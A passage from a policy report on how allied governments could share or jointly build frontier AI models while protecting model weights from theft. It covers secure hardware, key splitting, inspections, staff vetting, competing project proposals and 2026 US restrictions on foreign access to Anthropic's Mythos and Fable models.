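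However, a thief can't necessarily use all the permitted traffic. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking that the model produced each answer that leaves the site, and that each answer matches a request from outside. The thief would then have to hide pieces of the weights inside believable answers, which is much slower. Redwood Research adds that the developer could regularly rearrange the weights without changing the model's answers, so pieces stolen on different days would no longer fit together.

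Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* described the company's limits on outbound data as "preliminary" in May 2025. Anthropic expected to tighten them until even a thief who had taken over much of its systems would find it very hard to get the weights out unnoticed. Setting the limits had also forced the company to learn how data left its network, which helped it detect intruders.

None of this stops someone who can walk out with a storage drive. Redwood Research imagines a building with thick concrete walls, one entrance and a search of everyone who leaves. A developer could insist on that at a site it controlled. If the host supplied the guards, the limit would still protect the model from remote hackers, but the host could carry the weights out on a drive.

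### Secure weight modules

Gekker and colleagues describe a secure weight module, which would suit a distrusted host much better, but nobody has built one. It would store the weights and do all the calculations with them inside one tamper-resistant casing. The module would accept requests and return answers, but it would have no command for reading the weights. Urenco's partners accepted sealed centrifuges on similar terms.

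The module would have no operating system for an attacker to take over. It would keep the model's weights in one part of its memory and the requests and answers in another. The connections between them would be fixed and couldn't carry weights to the output. A separate monitor would watch for forbidden operations, and the module would erase its secrets if someone tried to open it.

Banks already keep encryption keys in sealed devices, but those devices contain fairly simple chips. A weight module would need something close to a full AI chip, and a large model would need several. The Nvidia chips that Asad and Grunseid tested each have 183 gigabytes of usable memory, so a two-terabyte model would need at least eleven of them. The casing would have to enclose them all, or the modules would need secure links to one another.

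Most of the parts still need years of work.

| Part | What is missing |
|---|---|
| Interface | A way to limit how much the answers reveal about the weights, on which little research exists |
| Chip | A design that can run a model but can't do anything else |
| Casing | Protection against the strongest states, which leading firms expect to take 18 months to 4 years |
| Keys and updates | Rules for who holds the keys, and a way to update the device without weakening it |
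| Complete module | All of the above in one device, probably several years from production |

The module would only run finished models, so a joint project would have to train its model elsewhere. It also wouldn't stop a partner from distilling the model through its answers. But it is the only proposal here that would let a host own the machine and keep it in its own building without having a practical way to copy the weights, provided the casing held.

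The module's design would determine whether the host still depended on the United States. If the module needed a new permit from Washington every month, the United States could still switch it off, but without that requirement the United States couldn't stop the host from using it after a quarrel. Engineers can build either version, so the partners would have to choose.

### Splitting the key

Partners could avoid giving one state sole control of the key by splitting it. With two states, if the key *k* is a string of ones and zeros, one state receives a random string *r* of the same length. The other receives *k* ⊕ *r*, which is *k* with its digits flipped wherever *r* has a one. Neither string alone reveals anything about the key, but anyone who has both can flip the digits back and recover it.

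A scheme that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979 works for larger groups and doesn't need every member to take part. To let any two members recover the key, whoever divides it draws a line with a random slope that crosses the vertical axis at a height equal to the key, then gives each member a different point elsewhere on the line. Two points determine the line and therefore the key. A member with only one point learns nothing about the key, because lines through that point can cross the axis at any height. Using a parabola raises the requirement to three members, and more complicated curves raise it further. Real systems use whole-number arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed limit, but the idea is the same.

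Suppose five states each have a 5 per cent chance of leaking what they hold in a given year, independently of the others. If each held the whole key, the chance of at least one leak would be 23 per cent. If a thief needed pieces from any three of them, the chance of the thief getting the key that year would be about 0.1 per cent. The members would have to replace their pieces regularly, because a thief could otherwise collect one this year and two more later. If they required all five pieces, every state would have a veto, and losing one piece would lock them all out for good.

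Splitting the decryption key among the states protects weights in storage and prevents any one state from moving them to a new site by itself. It does much less to protect a model in use, because the pieces must be combined before a machine can decrypt the weights. A spy who controls that machine can then copy the decrypted weights without having any piece of the key.

The members would therefore need a machine they all trusted, which is difficult if one country designs it. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) mention the long-standing suspicion that the NSA deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. They suggest fitting AI hardware with two security chips, each designed and made by a different bloc. The device would lock if the chips' outputs disagreed, so a hidden flaw in one chip wouldn't be enough to compromise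 the device. The blocs could also build separate protective casings, one inside the other. Aarne and Petrie have rivals such as the United States and China in mind, but allies who worry about American hardware could use the same design, though it would first need a lot of new engineering.

A much simpler version is available now. Anthropic already requires two people to authorise access to its weights, and Thiergart and colleagues include a similar rule in their draft standard for SL5, the security level meant to stop the strongest states. A joint project could require the two people to come from different countries. That wouldn't stop an attacker who bypassed the authorisation system, but it would prevent a single government from getting the weights by quietly ordering one of its citizens to hand them over.

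### Checking a partner's security

Partners that share a model will want evidence that the others are protecting it. A full account of a site's defences would provide that evidence, but it would also help an attacker. The partners need a way to check whether a site is secure without seeing the details of its defences or its customers' data.

Inspectors are the most practical answer. Gekker and colleagues recommend assessors with security clearances, strict rules for handling their findings and different levels of disclosure for different readers. An allied inspectorate could examine a site in detail and tell the other governments only whether the site met the agreed standard and whether any faults were fixed by a deadline. Gekker and colleagues also cite nuclear regulation in the United States, where at least two government inspectors work full time at every operating reactor. Permanent inspectors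 at a data centre could notice a missing server or an unfamiliar technician, which an annual visit would probably miss.

The inspectors would lack an established standard to inspect against. IAPS found that no security standard existed specifically for AI data centres, and Gekker and colleagues say that there is still no agreed procedure for auditing AI security. The SL5 draft of March 2026 is a start, but it is only version 0.1. Commercial teams that run test attacks can imitate criminals and some state hackers, but Gekker and colleagues say that none can fully imitate the best-resourced states. A site could therefore pass its test and still be vulnerable to the attackers that worry the partners most.

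A machine could do some of the checking by producing a signed proof that it runs an approved program, without revealing the data inside. But attacks on such proofs make them weak evidence if the machine's owner is the one trying to cheat. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a different check for a site where the host has promised to run models but not train them. Inspectors would divide the site's chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The groups could still answer questions in text, but they couldn't exchange enough data to take part efficiently in a large training run. The inspectors would need to see the cables, but not the host's code.

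Checking the chips themselves is harder. Aarne and Petrie propose taking apart and imaging one in every thousand devices. If someone had tampered with 1,000 devices, this would have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one. That would help against a state that needed many altered chips for secret training. But Aarne and Petrie note that stealing a model may take only one compromised device, which would have a 0.1 per cent chance of being inspected.

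Most of these ideas come from research on treaties between rivals. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) collects more than 20 methods in six layers, all meant to protect company and state secrets, and lists unsolved research problems. Scher and Thiergart judge that the vast majority of the approaches they studied need years of research, but that physical access can often substitute for missing technology. Such access is easier to arrange between allies, since Britain is more likely than China to let American inspectors into a data centre.

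Partners can also help one another without revealing much. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear explosions. The locks were simple enough to explain without giving away weapon secrets. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues think verification research is suitable for cooperation even between rivals, though they warn that a partner could hide a backdoor in anything the two sides build together.

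No inspection can prove that a partner hasn't already copied the model weights. Inspectors can confirm that the doors and networks are secure today, but a copy made last year would leave nothing for them to find.

### Training in several countries at once

Partners could also keep their chips in their own countries and train one model together over long-distance links. They would then not have to agree on where to put a single cluster. Whether this arrangement would protect the model depends on how they divided the work.

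In the most common method, each group of machines trains a complete copy of the model on different data. After each step, the groups exchange corrections to the weights, and every copy applies the same combined update. *Agora* (2026) explains that this method normally relies on fast, stable links and a set of similar chips under one operator. For a model with a trillion weights, one set of corrections at two bytes each is two terabytes, as large as the model itself. Sending it once over a ten-gigabit link would take 27 minutes, so the chips would spend nearly all their time waiting.

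Researchers have reduced this problem by exchanging corrections less often, compressing them, and letting the chips keep working while the data travels. *DiLoCoX* (Qi, Zhu and colleagues, June 2025) reported training a model with 107 billion weights over links of only one gigabit per second, with a negligible loss of quality. The method was 357 times faster than ordinary training over the same links. Because the comparison wasn't with a normal data centre, it doesn't show how much time a joint project would lose by splitting training between sites.

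Other work deals with unreliable partners and connections. *Go With The Flow* (Blagoev, Cox and colleagues, 2025) tested a method for training on machines in ten locations that could drop out at any time, and cut training time by up to 45 per cent compared with earlier methods. In *SPICE* (2026), from November, each site sends fewer corrections to more of the other sites. This method gave better training results than exchanging more data with fewer sites, and kept much of its speed when a link slowed temporarily. These results make training across borders look more practical, but none comes from a frontier model.

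If every country trains a complete copy of the model, a spy can choose among several sites, each of which holds the latest weights throughout the training run. The method also conflicts with limits on outbound data, because a site may legitimately need to send out as much data as the whole model contains, repeatedly. The SL5 draft confines directly accessible weights to isolated areas, each within a single facility, and requires encrypted physical media for any transfer above the outbound limit. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this may make training across several sites infeasible. They speculate about exchanging corrections once a day by carrying the media between sites.

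Partners could instead divide the model. Its layers work in sequence, so one country could hold the first third, another the middle and another the last, passing intermediate results along the chain. No country would need to hold the whole model, and none could run it without the others. A thief would have to steal all three parts to get the complete model. But a failure or political quarrel in any one country would stop everyone's work, unless the partners kept spare copies of each part elsewhere.

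Distance would also slow the finished model. Suppose its parts were in Toronto, London and Tokyo. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a trip around all three would take at least 0.13 seconds. If the model produced one token per trip, it could write no more than about eight tokens a second for each user. That might be acceptable for overnight research but would be frustrating in a conversation.

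*Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) aims to let partners train and run a model together without anyone assembling all the weights. It cites a public training run from 2025 that divided a model among participants this way. That model had 7.5 billion weights, less than a hundredth of the trillion in the example above.

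## Proposed joint projects and their rules on location, staff and access

No existing hardware can fully stop the owner of a building from copying a model that runs inside it. A joint project therefore also needs rules about where the machines are located, who may work on them and who receives the finished model. Two proposals, one led by the United States and one that excludes it, address some of these rules.

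### An American-led partnership

Belfield wrote his proposal for a "US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership" in September 2024 and posted it online in July 2025. Its members would be the United States and democratic allies such as Britain, the Netherlands, France, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia. The companies could include Nvidia, TSMC (the Taiwanese firm that makes most advanced chips), ASML (the Dutch firm whose machines TSMC depends on), and American developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent, Alphabet.

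Companies would build the computing cluster and could profit from the models. The American government would bring the parties together, find land and electricity quickly, and provide security. Belfield doesn't expect the government to nationalise the AI companies, because buying them would cost trillions of dollars and seizing them would meet strong legal and political opposition.

The project would grow in five phases.

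| Phase | What the members do |
|---|---|
| 1. Agreement | Settle the funding, companies and location, and order the next generation of AI chips in advance |
| 2. Pilot | Build a cluster and train one frontier model, with risk assessments and tests throughout |
| 3. Growth | If the pilot succeeds, pay for a larger cluster and a new model, with a fresh decision every one to two years |
| 4. Absorption | Bring in the remaining private and national projects |
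| 5. Agreements with rivals | Use the project to show rival states that nobody is training a dangerous model in secret |

They would order chips in advance because other buyers would already have taken the current generation. Belfield also thinks a long lead time suits governments, which buy more slowly than companies.

He requires the pilot to resist state-level espionage. On RAND's scale that means at least SL4, and probably SL5 for such an attractive target. Current best practice falls short of SL5, so the pilot would have to wait for those defences or begin with weaker ones.

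In the fourth phase, the members would still allow private training runs, but chip companies would sell their newest products first, or only, to the project, and private developers would get them a generation later. Belfield concedes that this could reduce perhaps four frontier projects to one, concentrate power and discourage different approaches. But it would also put most frontier training under the same security arrangements.

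Belfield rules out membership for rivals such as China because the risk of theft would be too high. The project might still give them edited risk assessments or even let them inspect the site. He says admitting a rival's experts would require very high information security, but he thinks governments have learned from decades of nuclear arms control how to manage such visits.

### Location and decisions

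The clusters would be in the United States, and American security agencies would run their physical security, cybersecurity and staff vetting. Belfield considered spreading the cluster across several countries. He cites an experiment in which a small model with 1.3 billion weights took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train that way. Newer methods have reduced that slowdown, but his other objections still apply. Several sites are harder to guard than one, and it is harder to convince outsiders that none of them is being used for a secret training run.

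Belfield considers having the members decide by consensus, by one vote per state, or by giving larger contributors more votes, as the International Monetary Fund does. Each could produce deadlock or let the other members outvote the United States. He therefore thinks it more likely that the United States would make the decisions and notify or consult the others. It would also have the greatest access to the models, much as it has first access to the capabilities of the F-35, the fighter programme he takes as his closest precedent.

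Allies could still negotiate terms before joining, object later and leave. Their bargaining power would probably be greatest before the first payment, because an ally that left after the pilot would leave behind a cluster on American soil that it had helped pay for. The Netherlands and Taiwan would keep some bargaining power after that, because each new cluster would need chips that can't be made without their companies. But Taiwan depends on American protection against China, so it could hardly use that power freely.

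### Queries or a copy of the weights

Belfield describes two ways to share a finished model. With structured access, people in the member countries would use the model through an interface, and the project would keep the weights. Alternatively, the project could transfer the weights to a licensed company or public agency in each country. That organisation could adapt the model for particular uses and offer access to it within the country.

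He considers structured access the safer of the two. But members may want copies of the weights, and running the model in several countries could make it faster and more efficient. A licensed holder also gives its government some protection against losing access, although the US government could still refuse to send the next model.

The second option would undo much of the benefit of keeping the clusters in the United States, because complete copies of the finished model would leave the country. Suppose each of the eight allies named above had one licensed holder, and each holder independently had a 3 per cent chance of leaking the weights in a given year. The chance of at least one leak among them that year would be 22 per cent, on top of the risk at the American cluster.

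Someone would have to monitor the licensed holders, because Belfield wants to stop them from copying the model, passing it on, or training it further in ways that would give it dangerous abilities. He suggests that the International AI Agency he proposes in the same paper could oversee both the transfers and the holders. That agency would need inspectors with access to every site, which would make its staff and files another target for spies.

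### How far the uranium comparison goes

Belfield compares the licensed holders to nuclear power stations. A central plant enriches uranium slightly and ships it to the stations as fuel, while inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that nobody diverts it. The customer can use nuclear power without running an enrichment plant.

The arrangement works for uranium partly because a state that diverted the fuel would have to enrich it further to make a bomb. The fuel usually contains 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, while a bomb normally uses about 90 per cent. The IAEA can therefore aim to detect a diversion of such fuel within a year, whereas stolen model weights could be in use within days.

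Inspectors can also detect missing uranium by weighing the stock and comparing the result with the records. A similar check would not reveal that someone had copied an AI model's weights, because the originals would still be there.

A smaller model distilled from the frontier one would be more like reactor fuel, though a thief could still train it further. Turning reactor fuel into bomb material takes a plant full of centrifuges, but removing a model's safeguards takes only a small fraction of the chips used to train it.

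The comparison with fuel supply is more convincing about why customers would follow the rules. A power station needs regular fuel deliveries, and a licensed holder would want each new model. A government caught breaking the rules would lose its place in the queue, and the model it already had would soon be out of date. That gives member states a reason to comply, but it does not deter a foreign spy inside the licensed company.

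### A project of bridge powers

The November 2025 memo by Abecassis and 28 co-authors proposes that mid-sized economies build frontier models without the United States. The co-authors include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and a former principal scientific adviser to the Indian government. The memo leaves the choice of members and most of the rules to the states that found the project.

Much of the computing power in the memo's plan is European. Germany's Jupiter supercomputer, with 24,000 AI chips, was already running when the memo was written. France expected a large machine called Alice Recoque in 2026, and the European Union planned five "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 specialised chips each by 2027. If all five opened on time, they would hold over half a million chips, but many of these would also have to serve other users. According to the memo's notes, the plan assumes continued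 access to chips sold largely by American companies.

The project would have a few core facilities, fewer than the number of member states, so that enough researchers worked in one place. Members could contribute money, computing power, data or people. Some countries might be founders and others only research partners, and the founders would take national security into account when deciding how much each country could do. Appointed managers would run the project day to day, and the member governments would oversee them. Abecassis and colleagues hope this would avoid the slow search for consensus that has held back some earlier international projects.

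The founders would also decide whether to license the finished models, run them centrally for all members, publish them or combine these approaches. The memo assumes licensing as an illustration. Publishing a model's weights would end any worry about its theft, but would also give away the lead that the members had paid for.

Interest in such cooperation continues, although a joint frontier model is only one form it could take. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argues that middle powers increasingly see the need to work together and that Britain should help them do so.

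### What the blueprint leaves out

The memo contains no plan to protect the project's own weights from theft. It sets no security level, proposes no vetting or clearances for staff, and assigns nobody to guard the sites. A short memo meant to win political support can't settle everything, but this omission matters because security requirements affect the project's cost, location and choice of members.

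Abecassis and colleagues discuss the danger of relying on foreign-owned computers, and they want an agreement on who owns the trade secrets members develop together. Neither point covers a Chinese or Russian agent on the staff, or a member government keeping a copy of the model for itself.

Abecassis and colleagues note in their memo that the most advanced closed models have reportedly crossed national security thresholds that call for strong measures to protect their weights. They argue that governments may therefore soon stop companies from publishing such models, which would leave the bridge powers without good models to download. If they are right, their own project's models would cross the same thresholds as soon as the project succeeded.

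Some features of the plan would make protection harder. Members would regularly share research findings, whereas RAND's experts would give sensitive methods only to the people who need them. The project might also train models across several countries. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a summary of the plan on the OECD's AI website, praises a partnership between GENCI, the French supercomputing agency, and the University of Bristol. The partnership works on federated learning, which trains one model at several sites without moving any country's data. This addresses governments' common objection to moving data, but in the usual version every site holds a full copy of the weights.

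Recruitment would also create friction with Washington. Abecassis and colleagues want to attract leading researchers home, many of whom would be leaving American laboratories. These researchers could lawfully bring their general skills but not their former employers' trade secrets, and the boundary is often unclear for methods they remember. American officials might come to see the project itself as a source of leaks and restrict the chips it needs.

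### Leaks, vetoes and copies

The two designs distribute access and control differently.

| | American-led project | Bridge-power project |
|---|---|---|
| Who could leak the weights | Staff at the American clusters, plus any licensed holders | Staff at the core facilities, at other sites that join in training, and at any licensed holders |
| Who could leak the methods | American staff, company staff and allied researchers sent to work there | Researchers from every member that takes part, and others who receive the findings |
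| Who decides | Mainly Washington | Appointed managers, under the members' oversight |
| Who could stop the work | Washington, and to some extent the chip-making allies | States that host core facilities, the largest funders, and Washington through chip exports |
| Who holds the finished weights | The project alone, or also a licensed body in each country | For the founders to decide |

Judged by these rules alone, the American-led project with structured access would be easier to protect, because it would have fewer copies of the model and one government would be responsible for guarding them. But only the United States could be sure of keeping the model after a dispute, so an ally that joined to reduce its dependence on Washington would still be dependent, though in a different way.

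The bridge powers would have more control over their own project, but the United States would keep a veto as long as the project relied on American chips. If it refused to sell more, they could keep running their existing clusters but couldn't build the next ones. Because the cost of a leading cluster nearly doubles every year, the project would quickly fall behind.

The bridge-power project would also need good counter-intelligence of its own. If Britain and Canada joined, they would bring experienced intelligence services, but much of what those services know comes from their partnership with the United States. They probably could not share it with the other members without American consent, so the project's security might depend on American goodwill even though the project was meant to do without the United States.

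### Staff rules at SL4 and SL5

Either project would need strict rules for its staff to keep out the strongest states. Belfield describes such rules at government facilities that handle secrets, and expects AI laboratories to become much more like those facilities if they fully adopt SL4 or SL5.

| Rule | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Clearance | Investigators examine a person's finances, drug use and sexual life, looking for anything that a spy could exploit |
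| Citizenship | Staff must be citizens, and at some sites must have been born in the country |
| Family and friends | Staff may have no close relations in hostile states, whose governments could threaten them |
| Travel | Staff need approval to go abroad, even to a scientific conference |
| Workroom | Sensitive work takes place in a sealed room without windows, which can be cramped, hot and stuffy |
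| Devices and software | Personal phones stay outside, and ordinary tools such as Slack and Zoom may be forbidden |

Americans call such a room a SCIF, short for Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility. Belfield compares working in one to working in a shipping container. The room makes it much harder to listen in or take a recording out, but nobody can do the work from home.

Under a need-to-know rule, even people with clearances would see only what their own work required. The person who prepares the training data might have no access to the model's design, and both that person and the designer might lack access to the weights.

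Belfield doubts that a company would adopt all this voluntarily, because it would lose staff to less strict competitors and some of the rules could be illegal for a private employer. He says an American company may not discriminate against non-citizens unless the government requires it. He concludes that governments would have to impose the rules on all the competing laboratories and help them comply.

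### Whom the rules would exclude

A citizenship rule would exclude many researchers, because the field depends heavily on migrants. The think tank MacroPolo looked at researchers whose papers were accepted in 2022 by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Of those who worked at American institutions, 38 per cent had taken their first degrees in China and 37 per cent in the United States.

If everyone in this group were a citizen of the country where they took their first degree, a rule that admitted only Americans would exclude 63 per cent of them. An allied project that also hired citizens of its other member states would lower that figure by at most 25 percentage points, because the largest foreign group comes from China.

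The true loss would differ from these figures, which are four years old and cover a conference's authors rather than a laboratory's staff. Many researchers who studied in China have since become American citizens, but a rule about relatives in hostile states could still exclude a naturalised citizen whose parents live in Shanghai.

The US government has already restricted access to frontier AI by nationality. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes a letter of 12 June 2026 in which the US commerce secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Such an order is simple to write, but it treats a British official with a high clearance the same as an anonymous customer. US export rules can also treat showing restricted technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so a joint project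 would need an exemption before its allied researchers could do their jobs.

The rules would also deter some eligible people. A researcher who can choose between several well-paid jobs may not want to discuss his sex life with an investigator or ask permission to attend a conference. This would be a particular problem for the bridge-power project, because Abecassis and colleagues hope to recruit people who dislike the secrecy of the big laboratories by offering them transparency, a sense of public purpose and adequate pay. Strict security would limit that transparency, but without strict security the project's models might be stolen.

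### Delay and closed debate

The most thorough American security clearance investigations have often taken more than six months in recent years, so a new recruit could wait longer for a clearance than the project's lead over open models lasts. Letting recruits start on less sensitive work would reduce the delay, but not for the most important jobs.

Divided teams also solve problems more slowly. At Los Alamos, General Groves wanted the scientists to know only what their own tasks required. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, persuaded him to allow regular meetings where scientists from different groups could discuss the whole problem. The meetings helped the work, but they also gave scientists such as Klaus Fuchs a wider view of the project.

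Belfield also worries that secrecy harms governments' judgement. In the 1950s many American officials and politicians believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in bombers and then in missiles. These claims were hard to check because of secrecy, and encouraged an arms race. He also cites Soviet fears of falling behind in biological weapons. Leaders of a secret AI project could similarly come to believe, wrongly, that China was ahead and skip safety tests to catch up.

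He suggests protecting whistleblowers, giving courts and the US Congress real oversight powers, and encouraging argument inside the project. He also expects an allied project to be more open than a national one, because several parliaments would debate the cost and the allies would demand evidence before important decisions. Such openness is plausible for budgets and general aims, but less certain for a worrying test result, which the strictest rules might restrict to twenty people from one country.

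Outside testers could provide some of the missing scrutiny. RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* proposes tiers of access, with each tester getting only what the test requires and only for a limited time. It also recommends that security concerns not obstruct safety-critical work. A joint project could use this approach for experts from member states with no staff at the main site. They could study the model's answers, for example, without holding its weights.

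### Would allies accept each other's clearances?

Neither Belfield nor Abecassis and colleagues say whether the members would accept each other's clearances. NATO's practice suggests they could, within limits. Each NATO government vets its own citizens to a common minimum standard, and the other members accept the resulting certificates for access to NATO secrets.

But a clearance doesn't give anyone the right to see a particular secret. The United States can accept Britain's word that an official is trustworthy and still mark a document as closed to all foreigners. It grants its own full clearances only to American citizens, with limited exceptions for foreigners whose skills it needs. An allied project would have to decide in advance which parts of its work were open to cleared staff from every member. Otherwise, British engineers might pass the vetting and still be denied entry.

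National standards also differ. Britain normally expects applicants for developed vetting, its most thorough standard check, to have lived in the country for ten years, which would rule out many researchers who had recently moved to London. Another member might accept a much shorter stay. If every member had to accept every certificate, a spy would apply through the country with the weakest checks. After their experience with Fuchs, the Americans might insist on seeing the evidence behind an ally's assurance.

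Sharing that evidence would carry its own risk. In 2015 the American government disclosed that hackers had stolen background investigation records on about 21.5 million people, and officials blamed China. A foreign intelligence service that stole a shared archive on the staff of the world's leading AI project would learn who was in debt, who drank and who had family abroad. It would be safer for each member to keep its own files and let a few officials from the others read them on site.

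Even the closest allies find this kind of integration difficult. CSIS found that rules, working culture and technology had not kept up with what the United States and Britain wanted from their intelligence partnership. The United States Studies Centre, an Australian research institute, describes a similar problem in the defence industry. American law treats Britain as part of the American technology and industrial base, but security rules have long made it hard to integrate the two countries' industries.

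### Sharing threat information instead

RAND's *Advancing U.S.–UK Cooperation to Secure Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (June 2026) proposes a smaller step, in which the United States and Britain would share information about threats to AI developers and work on common security standards, but would not share model weights.

Britain is a natural partner for sharing information about attacks because Google DeepMind has its headquarters and many of its researchers in London. A group that attacked a laboratory in San Francisco might try the same method in London a week later. If American officials passed on the method, the name of a suspicious supplier or a description of how recruiters had approached staff, DeepMind could look for the same signs. Laboratories in both countries would benefit without anyone gaining a new way to access a model.

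The information would be sensitive too, because a warning can reveal how an intelligence service learned of an attack, and the service could lose that source if the warning leaked. The two governments have long experience of this problem, and losing a source would usually do less damage than losing a frontier model. But many of the people who most need the warnings work for companies, and some lack clearances, so officials would often have to cut a warning down to what an engineer needs to block the attack.

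Common standards would help only if companies followed them. A separate study from RAND sets out four ways to bring that about.

| Model | How it would work |
|---|---|
| Regulation | The government enforces security standards on developers of high-risk models |
| Authorisation | The government approves developers that want to supply federal agencies |
| Industry certification | A consortium of companies certifies the firms that comply |
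| Supported self-regulation | Companies regulate themselves, while the government helps with standards, intelligence and technical expertise |

Supported self-regulation most closely matches the proposed cooperation with Britain and would probably be the quickest to start, but a company could ignore a rule it found too expensive. Authorisation would have more force over companies that want government contracts. Britain and the United States could agree to accept each other's approvals, so a developer that met the standard in one country could sell to both governments. Inspectors would still need to know enough about a site to judge it, so the question of clearances would arise again on a smaller scale.

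The advantage of this kind of cooperation is that the two governments could start without agreeing on who owns the weights, and could end it without either leaving the other a copy. It wouldn't give Britain a frontier model or protect it against an American cut-off.

Britain has a comparable arrangement with Canada. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), announced on 13 October, covers information about the risks and capabilities of frontier AI, good practice in testing models, and technical standards. The two countries' AI institutes will also explore coordinated tests and staff exchanges. Even a small exchange would require them to decide which models and test results visiting staff may see.

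## What governments have shared so far and what they have withheld

Britain's partnership with Canada covers information, test methods and visiting staff, and most official agreements on frontier AI cover little more. Some allied organisations have used American models that were not available to the public, and many allies buy American chips. No government appears to have given an ally the weights of a frontier model or trained such a model jointly with an ally.

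### Test results and research

In April 2024 Britain and the United States linked their institutes for testing advanced AI models. According to the UK AI Safety Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*, the two would test models jointly and share research findings, access to models and expert staff. Later that year they jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. They could share access only as far as the companies allowed, because neither institute could require a company to provide a model.

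The table compares the published texts and summaries of this agreement and two later ones.

| | UK and US institutes, 2024 | US–UK technology memorandum, September 2025 | UK–Australia memorandum, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and testing | Joint tests, shared findings | Good practice in measuring models, study of the most advanced ones | Shared information on capabilities and risks, joint research |
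| Staff | Transfers | Exchanges | Nothing |
| Models | Shared access | Joint work on scientific models | Nothing |
| Computing power | Nothing | Time on research computers | Nothing |
| Frontier model weights | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding* of September 2025 also covers nuclear energy and quantum technology. Its passage on the two institutes does not mention the joint tests and shared model access from 2024, though in such a broad document the omission may only be for brevity. The memorandum creates no legal obligations and commits neither government to any spending. It also takes effect only alongside progress on a separate trade deal, so a trade dispute can delay cooperation on AI. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that Washington had suspended the technology deal over such a dispute.

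The institutes' working relationship has lasted better than their formal agreements. Granados Hernández, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis in August 2026, quotes a description of the relationship as "very robust", built on Britain's membership of Five Eyes. However, the institutes did not need anyone's permission for their joint test of Kimi K3 in July, because that model is open.

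The United States gains from the relationship too. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the British institute has £360 million in government funding and about 100 staff, while the American one will receive about $10 million this year. The two sums may cover different periods, but Britain clearly has the larger operation.

Australia was still setting up its own institute when it signed its memorandum with Britain. Under the terms in the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026), British staff can help Australians learn to test a frontier model, but Australia would still have to get the model from its developer.

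### Who was allowed to use Claude Mythos

Access to Anthropic's Mythos models changed repeatedly during 2026.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April | Anthropic gives Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations to secure their software, and Britain's AISI tests it |
| April | The White House opposes a plan to extend access to 70 companies |
| 2 June | Anthropic announces access for about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries |
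| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars all foreigners from the new Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic switches both off for everyone |
| 26 June | Washington lets selected American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide, while Mythos 5 is cleared only for American organisations |
| 1 September | Anthropic releases Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI to test first |
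| September | The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, starts testing Mythos 5 |

In April, AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos for safety testing, and it published its findings within a week. The New York Times also reports that AISI gets no information about how the top models are trained, so its access reveals little that would help someone build a rival model.

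The June expansion was meant to bring in many more allies. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) does not name the new members, but Latent Space's *Anthropic to expand Mythos access to more than 15 countries* (2026) cites sources who listed the Five Eyes countries, NATO and the South Korean companies Samsung and SK. Each organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access, so some probably had none when the order came ten days later.

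Accounts differ on whether the EU had access to Anthropic's Mythos before losing it in June 2026. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June that ENISA would be the first EU body to get access. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey's *Access is Not Safety* reports that ENISA received the model on 2 June and lost it on 12 June. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) instead describes an offer of access that the EU lost within days. On 1 July a European Commission spokesman was still looking forward to more talks about getting Mythos, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). ENISA began its tests only in September. The EU therefore probably lost an offer of access in June, before its staff had started using the model.

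### The withdrawal in June

The US government's order reached Anthropic three days after Fable 5 went on sale. It required a licence for every foreign user, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic could not quickly separate its users by nationality, so it cut off Americans as well. AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the order, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

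Britain asked for an exemption, but a source close to Trump told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one, according to TNW's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. TNW also reports that British hospitals, financial firms and government researchers lost tools they had built around Fable 5. Legion, a legal software start-up, went to court because its developers in Canada had lost access, SC Magazine UK reports.

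The immediate damage was probably modest, because few organisations can have depended heavily on a three-day-old model and Anthropic's other models kept working. The cut-off lasted less than three weeks for Fable 5. Allies waited longer for Mythos 5, which the government cleared on 1 July only for American organisations, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic said it was working with the government to bring in international partners later.

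A future cut-off might affect foreigners more than Americans. According to SC Magazine UK, Fable 5 returned after a system was introduced to verify users' nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide for clients, advises AI companies to consider whether they need such controls. A company that had them could obey the next order by cutting off only foreigners, and Washington would face fewer complaints from American customers.

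### A licensing system with unpublished rules

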